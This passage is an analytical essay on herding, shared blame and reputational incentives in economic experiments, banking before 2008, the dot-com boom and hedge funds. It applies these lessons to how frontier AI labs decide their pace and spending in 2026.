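Simply hearing that someone else might do it anyway may also make people choose more selfishly. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, gave 2,414 Germans choices between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions, such as a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. Some read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. In the preliminary results, statements like this led to more selfish choices, especially about travel and clothing. Telling people that the seat might go to waste had a larger effect. A lab that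 has already paid for its computing power can argue both that another lab might go ahead and that the computing power might go to waste.

The norm among frontier labs is weaker than the one in Ziegler and colleagues' markets. Several leaders say the industry is moving too fast, but they have not agreed that it is wrong for any one lab to keep up. But frontier labs can't replace one another as easily as those traders could, because a rival short of chips and researchers cannot immediately take over all the work of a lab that steps back. This makes the labs more like the traders with limits, who held back much more often.

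### Letting someone else decide

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured blame by letting people spend points to punish others. In groups of four, one player could split 20 points equally, with 5 for everyone, or unequally, with 9 each for himself and a second player and 1 each for the other two. He could also let the second player choose. One of the two players who stood to lose from the unequal split could then spend 1 point to take away up to 7 from the others.

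A first player who chose the unequal split himself lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If he delegated the decision and the second player chose the unequal split, he lost only 1.31 points, while the second player lost 3.96. The two players' combined losses were about five points in both cases, so delegation shifted the blame without reducing it. First players seem to have anticipated this, because 56% delegated when punishment was possible and only 17% when it was not. Delegating was also the most profitable choice. When the game was repeated for ten rounds, delegation became more common, while the pattern of punishment stayed the same.

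A first player who let a die decide lost 2.98 points if the outcome was unfair, compared with 4.64 if he made the unfair choice himself. Using the die therefore shifted about a third of the blame away from him, whereas delegating to another person had shifted about two thirds.

The experiment is more relevant to the labs' requests for the government to set the pace than to a leader copying a rival, because copying doesn't delegate the decision. If a regulator approved a schedule that ended badly, the public would probably blame the regulator for much of it. Embedded evaluators who raised no objection might take some of the blame too. "The race" is a less useful scapegoat because, like the die, it isn't a person anyone can punish.

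It is less clear who takes the blame when several people act in turn. Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, had three people choose one after another between an equal and an unequal split for a group of six. In an earlier experiment with the same game, the person whose choice decided the outcome was punished most. With 270 participants and some changes to the rules, Kraus found that the heaviest punishment fell on the first person to choose the unequal split. If the public judges labs in this way, the first lab to release a dangerous kind of system will take most of the blame, and the others will risk less blame by following. That would encourage labs to match their rivals and make them wary of going first.

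### From students to chief executives

Most of these participants were students playing for a few euros or francs, under rules that made the harm certain and easy to understand. The head of a frontier lab has a board and lawyers, with billions of dollars at stake, and experts disagree about how likely the harm is. Leaders are also much more visible, which should make it harder for them to hide in a group. There are fewer of them too, so each lab has a better chance of being decisive. If each person in a group of eight would refuse 54% of the time, as people deciding alone did in the mouse experiment, the chance that the other seven all refuse is 1.3%. With five labs and the same refusal rate, the chance that the other four all refuse is 8.5%.

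Researchers also disagree about what caused some of the laboratory results. In an earlier mouse experiment, Falk and Szech found that 45.9% of people would kill a mouse when deciding alone and 75.9% in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir found the same main difference but attributed it to repetition, since people in the market had decided many times and the others only once. Lab leaders also face much the same decision repeatedly, so their scruples might weaken even without rivals. The experiments make it plausible that acting with others weakens restraint, but their percentages do not carry over to five chief executives.

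### Too many to punish

A regulator can reward companies for failing together even if nobody's feelings or reputation are involved. In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) show this with a model of two banks that each choose one of two industries to lend to. If one bank fails, the other buys it cheaply and the regulator doesn't need to step in. If both fail, the only buyers left are outsiders, who would run the banks less well, so the regulator rescues both unless that costs more than selling to outsiders. Threatening to close both would encourage the banks to choose different industries, but they know the regulator wouldn't carry out the threat.

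Suppose each industry has a 10% chance of collapse, independent of the other, and a collapse ruins every bank that lends to it. If two banks choose different industries, they have a 1% chance of failing together, and each has a 9% chance of surviving while the other fails. If they choose the same industry, they have a 10% chance of failing together and no chance of surviving alone. Choosing the same industry makes a collapse of the whole system ten times as likely, but each bank's own risk of failure stays at 10%. Each bank gives up a 9% chance to buy its failed rival cheaply and gets an extra 9% chance of a rescue. Correlated risk therefore benefits a bank if the rescue is worth more to it than the profit from buying a failed rival. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) states this condition.

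The regulator could make a rescue less attractive by taking most of the owners' shares. In the model, however, owners left with too small a stake choose bad projects, which limits how much the regulator can take. A large bank prefers to invest differently from small banks so that it can buy them if they fail, but a small bank usually can't buy a large one, so it has more reason to copy the large bank's investments. Acharya and Yorulmazer point to the years before the debt crisis of 1982–84, when regional American banks followed 24 large ones in lending to less-developed countries.

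Farhi and Tirole study rescues that authorities cannot aim at particular banks. When a central bank cuts interest rates to save banks with too much short-term debt, it affects the whole economy, and part of the cost is the same however few banks need help. Suppose this fixed cost is 30 and each bank's collapse would cost society 10. The central bank will then act only if more than three banks are in trouble. A bank can therefore count on a rescue only if it expects at least three others to gamble too. Farhi and Tirole call this collective moral hazard. Moral hazard means taking more risk because somebody else will bear part of the loss, and here each bank's risk-taking also makes it safer for the others to take risks. Breaking up large banks would not help in their model, because the problem is the total risk that banks take.

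For AI labs, the equivalent of a bank rescue would probably be leniency, such as a small fine when a lab that offended alone would have been closed. The equivalent of buying a failed bank would be taking on the customers and researchers of a lab the government had shut down. Labs that valued the leniency more would have a reason to run the same risks as each other, unless the law made each lab liable for its own share of the harm. But regulators rescue banks because the economy needs them to keep lending. After a disaster caused by AI systems, the public might want all the labs closed, in which case failing together would not protect them.

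### How sharing changes the decision

In this invented example, a lab expects its reputation to suffer by *c* if its product causes harm and by *d* if it holds back needlessly. If the chance of harm is *p*, a lab that cares only about its reputation holds back when *p*·*c* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*d*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *d*/(*c* + *d*).

| Situation | *c* | *d* | Holds back if *p* is above |
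|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Rivals press on, so four labs split the blame for harm | 25 | 10 | 29% |
| Rivals hold back, so four labs split the embarrassment of needless caution | 100 | 2.5 | 2% |

If the lab puts the chance of harm at 20%, it holds back when it would take all the blame and goes ahead when it would take only a quarter. Embarrassment can be shared as well, so a lab that puts the chance anywhere between 2% and 29% will do whatever its rivals do, without changing its mind about the danger. These figures assume that blame is split equally, which it may not be. If acting with others only halved the blame, the threshold in the second row would be 17%.

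### When nobody is left to assign blame

Concern for reputation gives a leader the least reason to be cautious about the worst outcomes, because a disaster that killed everyone would leave no one to think badly of the lab that caused it. For such a disaster, *c* would be zero, and a leader who cared only about reputation would go ahead unless it were certain. If half of the possible disasters were of this kind, the average value of *c* would halve. The threshold would then rise from 9% to 17% for a lab that would take all the blame, and from 29% to 44% for one that would take a quarter of it.

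A leader still cares about his own life and other people's, and he doesn't care less because rivals made the same mistake. Suppose he counts such a disaster as a loss of 1,000 on the same scale. If his decision alone determined whether it happened, he would hold back whenever the chance of disaster was above about 1%.

If his rivals could also cause the disaster, he has to estimate how much his slowdown would reduce the chance of it. Suppose the chance is 10%, so that he loses 9 on average from needless caution. Slowing down is worth it if it lowers the chance by more than 0.9 percentage points. If he thinks it would lower the chance by only half a point, he keeps going, for the same reason that people in the groups of eight took the money when they thought refusing would save nothing.

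The larger the loss from a disaster, the smaller the reduction in risk needed to justify a leader's decision to stop. If the loss is 10,000, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is enough. This supports Geoffrey Irving's view that people at frontier labs should stop, provided that one lab's stopping makes disaster at least slightly less likely. But a leader who believes that disaster is more likely if less careful rivals take the lead will conclude that he should continue, and the more he fears disaster, the more determined he will be to stay ahead.

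## Did bankers before 2008 follow one another into risks they doubted?

Charles Prince, who ran the American bank Citigroup from 2003 to 2007, is the banker people most often quote as an example of herding. In July 2007, shortly before credit markets froze, he was discussing the bank's leveraged loans, which go to companies already deep in debt, often so that a private equity firm can buy them. He said that when the music stopped "things will be complicated", but that as long as it was playing "you've got to get up and dance", and that Citigroup was still dancing. The wording comes from the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. *Curbing the Credit Cycle* (Aikman, Haldane and Nelson, 2010) dates the remark to 2006 and leaves out the words about the music stopping, the part that suggests he had doubts.

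Prince later told the Commission that interest rates had been low for so long that private equity firms could demand very favorable terms. "It was not credible for one institution to unilaterally back away", he said, so he had suggested that regulators tighten lending standards for all the banks. Henry Paulson, then Treasury secretary, recalls in his memoir *On the Brink* (2010) that at a dinner in the summer of 2007 Prince asked whether regulators could rein in some of the riskier practices, given the competition among banks. Both accounts date from after the crash, but in both Prince wanted regulators to restrain all the banks at once. The heads of the AI labs made much the same request in 2026.

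This explanation is mostly about losing customers, which is a payoff externality. A private equity firm that Citigroup turned away could have borrowed from a rival, so Citigroup would have lost the fees without making the takeover any safer. Reputation may have mattered too, since shareholders would have compared Citigroup's profits with those of banks that kept lending, but Prince's explanation doesn't mention it. Bill Thomas, the Commission's vice chairman, compared Prince to a lemming, according to Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010).

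### The losses Prince did not see coming

The losses that led Prince to resign, Citigroup's worst in 2007, came from collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) rather than leveraged loans. CDOs are bundles of debt, in this case largely mortgage debt, cut into slices. The top slices, called super-senior, lose money only after the slices below them have been wiped out, and almost everyone considered them extremely safe. Prince told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (*Interview of Charles O. Prince*, 2010) that he had not known about the bank's CDO positions in 2006 or early 2007. One Saturday in the fall of 2007, his finance chief called to say that the expected loss had risen from a few hundred million dollars to $8 billion, and Prince submitted his resignation that Monday.

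He told the interviewers that even if he had known, he could hardly have ordered his traders to sell. He would have had to say he expected the worst property crash since the Depression, and "I think I would have sounded like a lunatic". This sounds like a fear of standing out. But he also said that until October 2007 everybody believed the super-senior slices were safe. A banker who shares the common view isn't herding in the strict sense, because his own information doesn't contradict it.

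Prince had a motive to say that everyone believed in the boom, whether or not he privately doubted it, because saying so spread the blame. *Former Citibank heads testify on crisis* (Chiotakis, 2010) reports that he apologized in his public testimony and said that Citigroup's management, "like so many others", had not foreseen the collapse. His claim therefore needs support from people who had less to gain by making it.

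Prince lost his job even though other banks had very similar problems. He said that Citigroup did not realize this when he resigned. But Stan O'Neal, the head of the investment bank Merrill Lynch, had left only days earlier after losses of about the same size. Sharing the blame may do little for the first firms to report a loss, since nobody yet knows how many others will follow.

There is better evidence of doubt at Fannie Mae, one of two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. By 2005 it was losing business to Wall Street firms that accepted riskier loans. That June its head of single-family lending, Thomas Lund, warned fellow executives of dangers including a housing bubble and borrowers taking on too much debt. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, he told them they could keep their standards and lose revenue, market share and customers, or "meet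 the market where the market is". The board decided to keep the standards for the time being while preparing to compete. By September, internal reports showed that the company was already buying more of the riskier loans.

Lund put his worries on record two years before the crash, so hindsight cannot have shaped them. Freddie Mac, the other government-sponsored company, fired its chief risk officer, David Andrukonis, before the crash. Its chief executive, Richard Syron, said one reason was that Andrukonis was worried about looser lending standards. Syron later conceded that Andrukonis had been able to "foresee the market better than a lot of the rest of us".

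### Hiding losses until everyone has them

Rajan (1994), in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, explained how bankers might go on lending after learning that some borrowers will never repay. A banker can cut those borrowers off and report a loss, or renew their loans so that the borrowers seem to be keeping up, which is called evergreening. *Portfolio and Financing Adjustments for US Banks* (2006) sets out the two assumptions on which Rajan's result depends. Banks must be able to disguise their earnings for a short time, and investors must care more about a manager's ability in normal times than in a recession, when they expect every manager to do badly.

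Aikman and colleagues use a simplified version of this model. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose half of all bankers are able. In good times, an able banker's loans always do well and a less able banker's do well half the time. In bad times, everyone's loans fail. Investors see only what a bank reports, and they don't know for certain whether times are good.

| Investors' confidence that times are good | Chance that the banker is able if he reports a loss | If he reports no loss | Gain from hiding a loss |
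|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 67% | 42 points |
| 20% | 47% | 67% | 20 points |

Hiding a loss is expensive because the bank has to put more money into a bad loan. A banker who thinks this is worth the cost only if it improves his reputation by at least 22 points will hide losses when times seem good and admit them when times seem bad.

Investors may work out that every banker with bad loans is hiding them. A clean report then leaves their estimate of the chance that a banker is able at 50%. Admitting a loss in apparently good times would lower it to 25%, so bankers keep hiding bad loans even though doing so no longer improves their reputations.

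Investors judge economic conditions partly by how many banks report losses, so each bank's decisions depend on what the others do. If a bank reports a loss while its rivals report profits, the loss looks like its own fault. Once several have admitted losses, investors suspect a general downturn, and the remaining banks can admit theirs with less blame. The IMF (2011) adds that in good times a bank may be unwilling even to slow its new lending, because investors could take this as a sign that it had run out of good borrowers. In bad times, all the banks have a reason to cut back together and blame the economy.

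Aikman and colleagues note that when conditions are neither very good nor very bad, the banks are in a coordination game in which either all of them take risks or all of them hold back. In their model, making risky policies more costly discourages each bank directly and also leads it to expect more caution from the others.

Rajan looked for evidence in New England. During the region's property boom, construction lending more than quadrupled at commercial banks and grew about tenfold at savings banks, and a banking crisis followed in the early 1990s. He found the episode consistent with the assumptions and predictions of his theory. But a collapse in property prices hurts every local bank at once, so banks that didn't care about their reputations would also have reported losses and cut their lending at about the same time.

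An AI lab that finds a serious flaw in a new model faces a similar choice. A delay may look like incompetence if its rivals' releases seem to be going smoothly, but it would look prudent after an accident at another lab. By Rajan's reasoning, labs would tend to admit problems at around the same time, so his model is more relevant to what labs disclose than to how fast they work.

### Careers and conformity

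Jean-Claude Trichet, then governor of the Bank of France, complained in 2001 that some market operators thought it "better to be wrong along with everybody else" than to risk being right or wrong alone (quoted in Dasgupta, Prat and Verardo, *The Price Impact of Institutional Herding*, 2010). If he was right, the people with the most to fear from being wrong alone should conform the most. Economists have tested this by comparing professionals at different stages of their careers.

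Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, found that younger managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs after poor results. Younger managers also held more conventional portfolios and took less of the risk that makes a fund's returns differ from the market's. These findings fit reputational herding, but a cautious beginner could also stay close to the market without copying anyone.

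*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000), by Hong, Kubik and Solomon, comes closer to isolating the penalty for standing out, because it compares stock analysts whose forecasts were equally accurate. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for forecasts far from the consensus. They also stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised their forecasts more often. Employers seem to have punished deviation itself, as the theory of reputational herding requires.

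These results fit Avery and Chevalier's theory that managers become more willing to dissent as they learn their own ability. They fit less well with Prendergast and Stole's prediction that young managers exaggerate their own information and older ones cling to past decisions. AI lab leaders are well established, so this evidence suggests they should feel less pressure to conform than junior analysts do.

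Dasgupta and colleagues model a market in which fund managers trade alongside people who have no reputation to protect and care only about trading profits. Like Ben in the earlier example, a manager with bad information is reluctant to sell a share that several others have just bought. A manager with good information will pay more than the share is worth to join in. The other traders refuse to buy at the inflated price, and they sell if their information is bad. The share price therefore keeps rising for a while and later falls back. Several studies have found this pattern after fund managers bought or sold together.

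Prices could follow the same path if fund managers were simply too enthusiastic. A better test would compare people who have the same information but differ in whether outside investors judge them. Few such comparisons are possible in the AI industry because almost every frontier lab depends on outside investors or on a parent company that does.

### Similar choices do not prove copying

Researchers usually measure herding by counting how many people move in the same direction and subtracting what chance would produce. Suppose ten banks each decide, as if by tossing a coin, whether to hold more cash or less. The number choosing less will differ from five by about 1.2 on average. If eight banks cut their cash, the difference is three, so the excess over chance is about 1.8 banks, or 18 percentage points.

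Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992) introduced this measure in a study of American pension fund managers and found an average excess of only 2.7 points. If managers would otherwise be equally likely to buy or sell a typical share, about 53% traded it in one direction and 47% in the other. Dasgupta and colleagues cite the study as part of "extensive empirical evidence" of herding, but an effect this small is consistent with a good deal of independent judgement.

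Bonfim and Kim, in *Liquidity Risk in Banking: Is There Herding?* (2012), looked at how European and North American banks funded themselves in the years around the crisis. Liquidity risk is the danger that a bank will run short of cash when depositors and lenders want their money back. Banks influence one another, so a simple comparison cannot show who is following whom. After adjusting for this, Bonfim and Kim found significant herding only among the largest banks. Those banks were also the most likely to expect a government rescue, so even if they did copy one another, that would not show they did it for the sake of their reputations.

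People may also act alike without influencing one another. If interest rates jump, many investors will sell shares because shares have become less attractive, even if they cannot see anyone else selling. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding", and Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, call it clustering. Before 2007, banks faced the same low interest rates, relied on the same credit ratings and had seen the same long rise in house prices. Three members of the Inquiry Commission, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, made a related argument in their *Dissenting Statement*. They noted that credit bubbles appeared in both the United States and Europe, and argued that the main explanation should be something common to both.

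Competition can produce the same pattern. Gorton and He attribute swings in lending to the way banks compete for borrowers, which changes how carefully banks investigate borrowers and how much they lend. In their account, booms and credit crunches can occur without any change in the wider economy and without bankers worrying about their own reputations.

Bikhchandani and Sharma suggest removing the effect of public information, such as a change in interest rates, before checking whether people's choices are still unusually alike. Any remaining similarity might come from information cascades, reputation or the way firms pay their managers. They doubt that researchers can separate these causes without knowing what each person expected to happen. The same difficulty arises with the AI labs, so their common pace alone is not a sign of herding.

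### What bankers did with their own money

Bankers' private investments give some idea of what they expected. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) traced the home purchases and sales of about 400 mid-level managers in securitization, the business of turning mortgages into securities, and compared them with those of lawyers and of stock analysts who did not cover housing companies. If the securitization managers had known a crash was coming, they should have sold their homes or at least put off buying larger ones. On average they did neither, and some groups bought second homes or moved to more expensive houses during the boom.

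This is strong evidence because the managers had no obvious professional reason to pretend. An employer might notice if a mortgage trader voiced doubts about housing, but would be unlikely to know or care if he rented. The main limitation is that these were middle managers, whose superiors may have known more or thought differently.

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found that the chief executives of nearly 100 American banks did not sell down their shares before the crisis and lost an average of roughly $30 million each. Banks whose chief executives had more of their wealth tied to the share price did no better than others, and perhaps did worse. In the simple model of Ada and Ben, a large enough stake stops a manager from copying a rival against his own judgement, but such a stake could not have helped bankers who thought the investments were good.

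Keeping shares is weaker evidence of belief than buying a house. Investors watch for sales by insiders, so a worried chief executive might keep his shares to look confident. Some executives also could not sell freely. Prince told the Commission's interviewers that Citigroup required its leaders to keep 75% of the stock they received. He could have sold the other quarter but kept it as the price fell from more than $52 to 97 cents. Keeping shares he was free to sell suggests more confidence than his remark about dancing does.

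Other evidence suggests that senior bankers misjudged the danger. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *FCIC Final Report* concluded that senior executives at Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and the Swiss bank UBS apparently did not accept, or perhaps even understand, the risks of the CDOs they were creating. At Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008, executives overrode their own risk managers and bought more property as the market weakened, because the same strategy had worked in earlier slumps. It is hard to explain this move against the market as a wish to look like everyone else.

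Even Prince's doubts about leveraged loans may not have been very strong. Minutes of a 2007 meeting of bank supervisors, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) used at its hearing, record that Citigroup's senior management "did not fully appreciate" the risk in either its leveraged loans or its super-senior CDOs. Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who chaired the executive committee of Citigroup's board, said he had worried about excesses in 2005 and 2006 but had not foreseen how many other things would go wrong at the same time, according to Courthouse News.

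Supervisors who worked full-time inside Citigroup also missed the danger. Prince said they had offices at the bank and could see everything it was doing, but did not ask the questions that would have exposed the CDO losses. Embedded evaluators at AI labs could make a similar mistake if they shared the labs' assumptions. They would be more useful against a danger that a lab's staff already recognized but had reasons not to act on.

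Bankers' personal investments suggest that most of them did not think the others were wrong. Such sincere belief is consistent with an information cascade but counts against reputational herding. The evidence for reputational herding is stronger for junior analysts and young fund managers, whose employers could easily replace them.

Unlike most of these bankers, the heads of the AI labs described the danger in public while they were still adding to it. Their closest counterparts are Prince, who asked regulators to restrain lending for takeovers, and Lund, who listed the risks of following the mortgage market. Both men had doubts during the boom, but each said he followed the market mainly because customers would otherwise go elsewhere. Neither said he feared being wrong alone.

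## What happened to firms that stood apart in technology investment booms?

Prince and Lund both went along with their markets, so their cases can't show what would have happened to a banker who refused. Some prominent investors did stay out of the internet boom of the late 1990s. During that boom, telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fiber, the glass cable that carries most internet traffic, and investors bought technology shares at prices that only extraordinary growth could justify. The shares peaked in March 2000, and two of the largest network builders, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002.

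### A false belief about traffic

Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, according to *Internet growth*, which Odlyzko wrote while he was a researcher at the telephone company AT&T. Many people in the industry believed it was doubling every three or four months. Odlyzko quotes James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, who told financial analysts in 2000 that the faster rate proved that the supply of fiber could not keep up with demand.

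Traffic that doubles every three months grows 4,096-fold in three years, while traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold. A company that built for the faster rate would have ended up with about 500 times the capacity it needed. Odlyzko also calculated that if the faster rate had held from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have been drawing about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

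The claim had been briefly true in 1995 and 1996. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated it, citing UUNET, a large internet network that WorldCom owned. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the department's figure to a white paper from the software company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell of UUNET. In a follow-up message, *Re* (2010), Odlyzko pointed out that UUNET's executives had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network. By the time the figure reached the government, it was taken to describe traffic on the whole internet. Hirshleifer and Teoh argue that some ideas about investment survive because they spread easily, and this one was short, dramatic and hard for outsiders to check.

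According to Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*, a reposted news story, the belief led more than a dozen companies to build expensive networks. That resembles an information cascade, since every new network seemed to confirm that demand was enormous. Yet Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman published a better estimate in 1998, and a later study by J.P. Morgan and McKinsey reached much the same figure. Network companies also had their own traffic data, but a company whose traffic was only doubling every year could have concluded either that the popular figure was wrong or that it was losing ground to its rivals and needed to build faster.

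It is hard to say how many executives privately doubted the figure. In *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences*, Odlyzko (2010) calls gullibility the main cause of bubbles. If he is right, most of the overbuilding was a sincere mistake rather than herding in the strict sense.

When investors judge companies against one another, one company's false results can make honest ones look badly run. WorldCom inflated its profits in a fraud that came to about $11 billion and became public in 2002. Until then, executives at more careful companies such as AT&T and Sprint had to explain to investors why they could not match its margins.

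### The funds that bought shares they thought were overpriced

In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) found that hedge funds invested heavily in technology shares during the bubble. Many economists had expected them to bet against it, because hedge funds, which invest for wealthy people and institutions, face fewer restrictions than ordinary funds and can sell short (borrow a share and sell it in the hope of buying it back for less). The study covered the holdings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. In March 2000, the most highly priced technology shares made up 31% of the managers' stock holdings but only 21% of the whole market. The funds' returns indicate that short sales did not cancel out these purchases.

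The managers seem to have been skilled investors. On average, their stake in a technology company was largest three months before its share price peaked, and they sold while other investors were still buying. The technology shares they picked beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, while their other shares did no better than average. Brunnermeier and Nagel concede that they cannot rule out luck with three years of data.

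One explanation for why investors buy shares they expect to collapse comes from a model by Abreu and Brunnermeier, in which a bubble keeps growing until enough large investors sell. No hedge fund could burst the technology bubble by itself, since the largest rarely had more than $20 billion and Nasdaq shares were worth over $5 trillion. A manager who sold early would give up the remaining gains without stopping the bubble, so he stayed in for as long as he expected the others to. Lab leaders make a similar argument about slowing down alone. The fund managers were following their own judgement about when prices would fall, and they made money by doing so.

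Julian Robertson's firm, Tiger Management, sold nearly all its technology shares in 1999, and one of its main funds seems to have bet against them. As prices kept rising, clients began to leave. Tiger lengthened the notice they had to give from three months to six, but the fund still lost about a quarter of its assets to withdrawals in the last three months of 1999. In March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall, Robertson announced that he was closing the fund. By the end of that year, the most expensive of these shares had lost more than half of their gains since 1998.

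Soros Fund Management held about as few of these shares as Tiger at the end of 1998. In early 1999, its chief investment officer, Stanley Druckenmiller, bet too early on a crash. In the third quarter of that year, the firm raised technology from less than 20% of its stock holdings to about 60%. Investors added money while prices rose and withdrew some when they fell, but the firm survived.

This is one of the clearest penalties for standing alone in the history of finance. Tiger's clients judged Robertson before they could know whether he was right, and by the time they could, he had too little money left to benefit. Still, the comparison rests on two firms, and Tiger's clients had other reasons to complain, including heavy losses on the Japanese yen in 1998. Another large manager, Omega Advisors, also kept its technology holdings low and stayed in business. Fear for his reputation also does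 not fully explain why Druckenmiller changed course. He later said that he had watched younger colleagues make money from technology shares and, against his better judgement, had been unable to stop himself from buying back in near the peak.

### Overinvestment without reputations

Companies can invest too much in a new technology even if nobody is judging their managers. DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer (2007) show in *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts* that this can happen when people will later compete for scarce goods. If your neighbors get rich from a new technology and you don't, they will outbid you for those goods.

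Suppose a technology has a one-in-four chance of tripling an investor's money and otherwise loses it all. On average, it loses 25 cents on the dollar. Everyone starts with $100, and your neighbors each invest $50. If the technology succeeds, they will have $200 each, and house prices will rise so much that you will need at least 60% of their wealth to stay in the area. If you keep your $100 in cash, you will have to leave. If you invest $10, you will have $120 and can stay. That investment loses $2.50 on average, but this may be a reasonable price for insurance against having to move.

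In this model, rational people who dislike risk may invest so much that the expected return is negative, and they overinvest more when the technology is riskier. A companion paper, *Relative Wealth Concerns and Financial Bubbles* (DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, 2008), applies the idea to financial markets, where investors crowd into risky assets even though the bubble will probably burst. For AI companies, the scarce resources are chips, electricity and researchers. A company that invests little while its rivals succeed may later be unable to afford any of them.

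Another explanation is that companies misjudge what their rivals will do. Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, studied dry bulk ships, which carry cargoes such as grain, coal and iron ore. When ships were earning a lot, owners paid high prices for used ships and ordered many new ones, then earned poor returns. In their model, owners expect high demand to last longer than it will and pay too little attention to how many ships their rivals are ordering. Greenwood and Hanson estimate that even modest mistakes of this kind can produce very large swings in prices and investment.

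Suppose ten owners have ten ships each, a ship must earn $4 million a year to be worth buying, and a surge in trade has raised each ship's earnings from that level to $8 million. Each extra ship at sea lowers every ship's earnings by $100,000. An owner who orders five ships and ignores his rivals' orders expects each ship to earn $7.5 million. But if all ten owners order five, each ship earns only $3 million, and all the owners lose money. If half of the surge in trade has also faded by the time the new ships arrive, each ship earns only $1 million.

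These two explanations predict opposite responses when a company learns that its rivals are about to invest more. A shipowner who had been neglecting the competition would cut his order, while a company afraid of being outbid would increase its own. The large AI companies announce their spending plans every quarter, so each can see what the others intend.

### Spending on AI in 2026

Capital spending is money spent on things that last, such as buildings and computers. The table shows, in billions of dollars, what the four largest American spenders planned for 2026 at different points in the year. Fitzgerald (2026) compiled the figures in *Follow the CAPEX*.

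| | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | at least 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. According to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026), the data company FactSet put the 2026 total near $800 billion in a broader estimate that includes some leases and customers' advance payments.

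All four companies raised their plans during the year while watching the others do the same. That fits the fear of being outbid better than it fits neglect of the competition, though companies can know their rivals' plans and still not think through the consequences. It also fits the simpler explanation that customers wanted more computing power. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Microsoft both reported strong growth in their cloud businesses in October (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*), whereas companies in the fiber boom built for traffic that did not exist.

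Executives have explained why they would rather build too much than too little. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was a higher risk for Meta.

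The arithmetic is the same as for a lab weighing blame for harm against the embarrassment of needless caution. If having too little capacity costs a company ten times as much as having too much, it should build whenever the chance of needing the capacity is above 9%. This reasoning assumes that customers could switch to rivals, but it doesn't depend on the chief executive's reputation.

The balance is different for a company that could go bankrupt. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, Patel asked why Anthropic did not buy more computing power if it expected such rapid progress. Amodei put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He also said that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. A company growing that fast has to order computing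 power long before it knows next year's sales. If it has revenue of $10 billion and commits to spending $80 billion because it expects another tenfold rise, a threefold rise would leave it $50 billion short. Amodei had warned in December 2025 that some competitors were taking too much risk with commitments of this kind. He was willing to be publicly less aggressive than his rivals when a mistake would probably bankrupt his own company.

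### Google, Apple and Microsoft as laggards

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but did not release it. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Pichai and Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told employees that Google had to move more cautiously than a startup because it had more reputation to lose. Within weeks the press reported a "code red" inside the company, and in February 2023 Google hurriedly presented a rival chatbot called Bard. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said of Google at the time that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet's shares fell by about 8% in a day, a loss of roughly $100 billion.

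The drop was probably a punishment both for being late and for rushing. The shares recovered within a few months. After Google's image generator produced historically absurd pictures in early 2024, some analysts and commentators called for Pichai to go, but Alphabet's founders, who hold a majority of the votes, kept him. By the end of 2025 opinion had reversed. Google's Gemini 3 model had impressed reviewers, Altman had declared a "code red" of his own at OpenAI, and Alphabet's shares had risen by about 65% in a year. But investors were rewarding Google for catching up, and few of them concluded that it had been right to wait.

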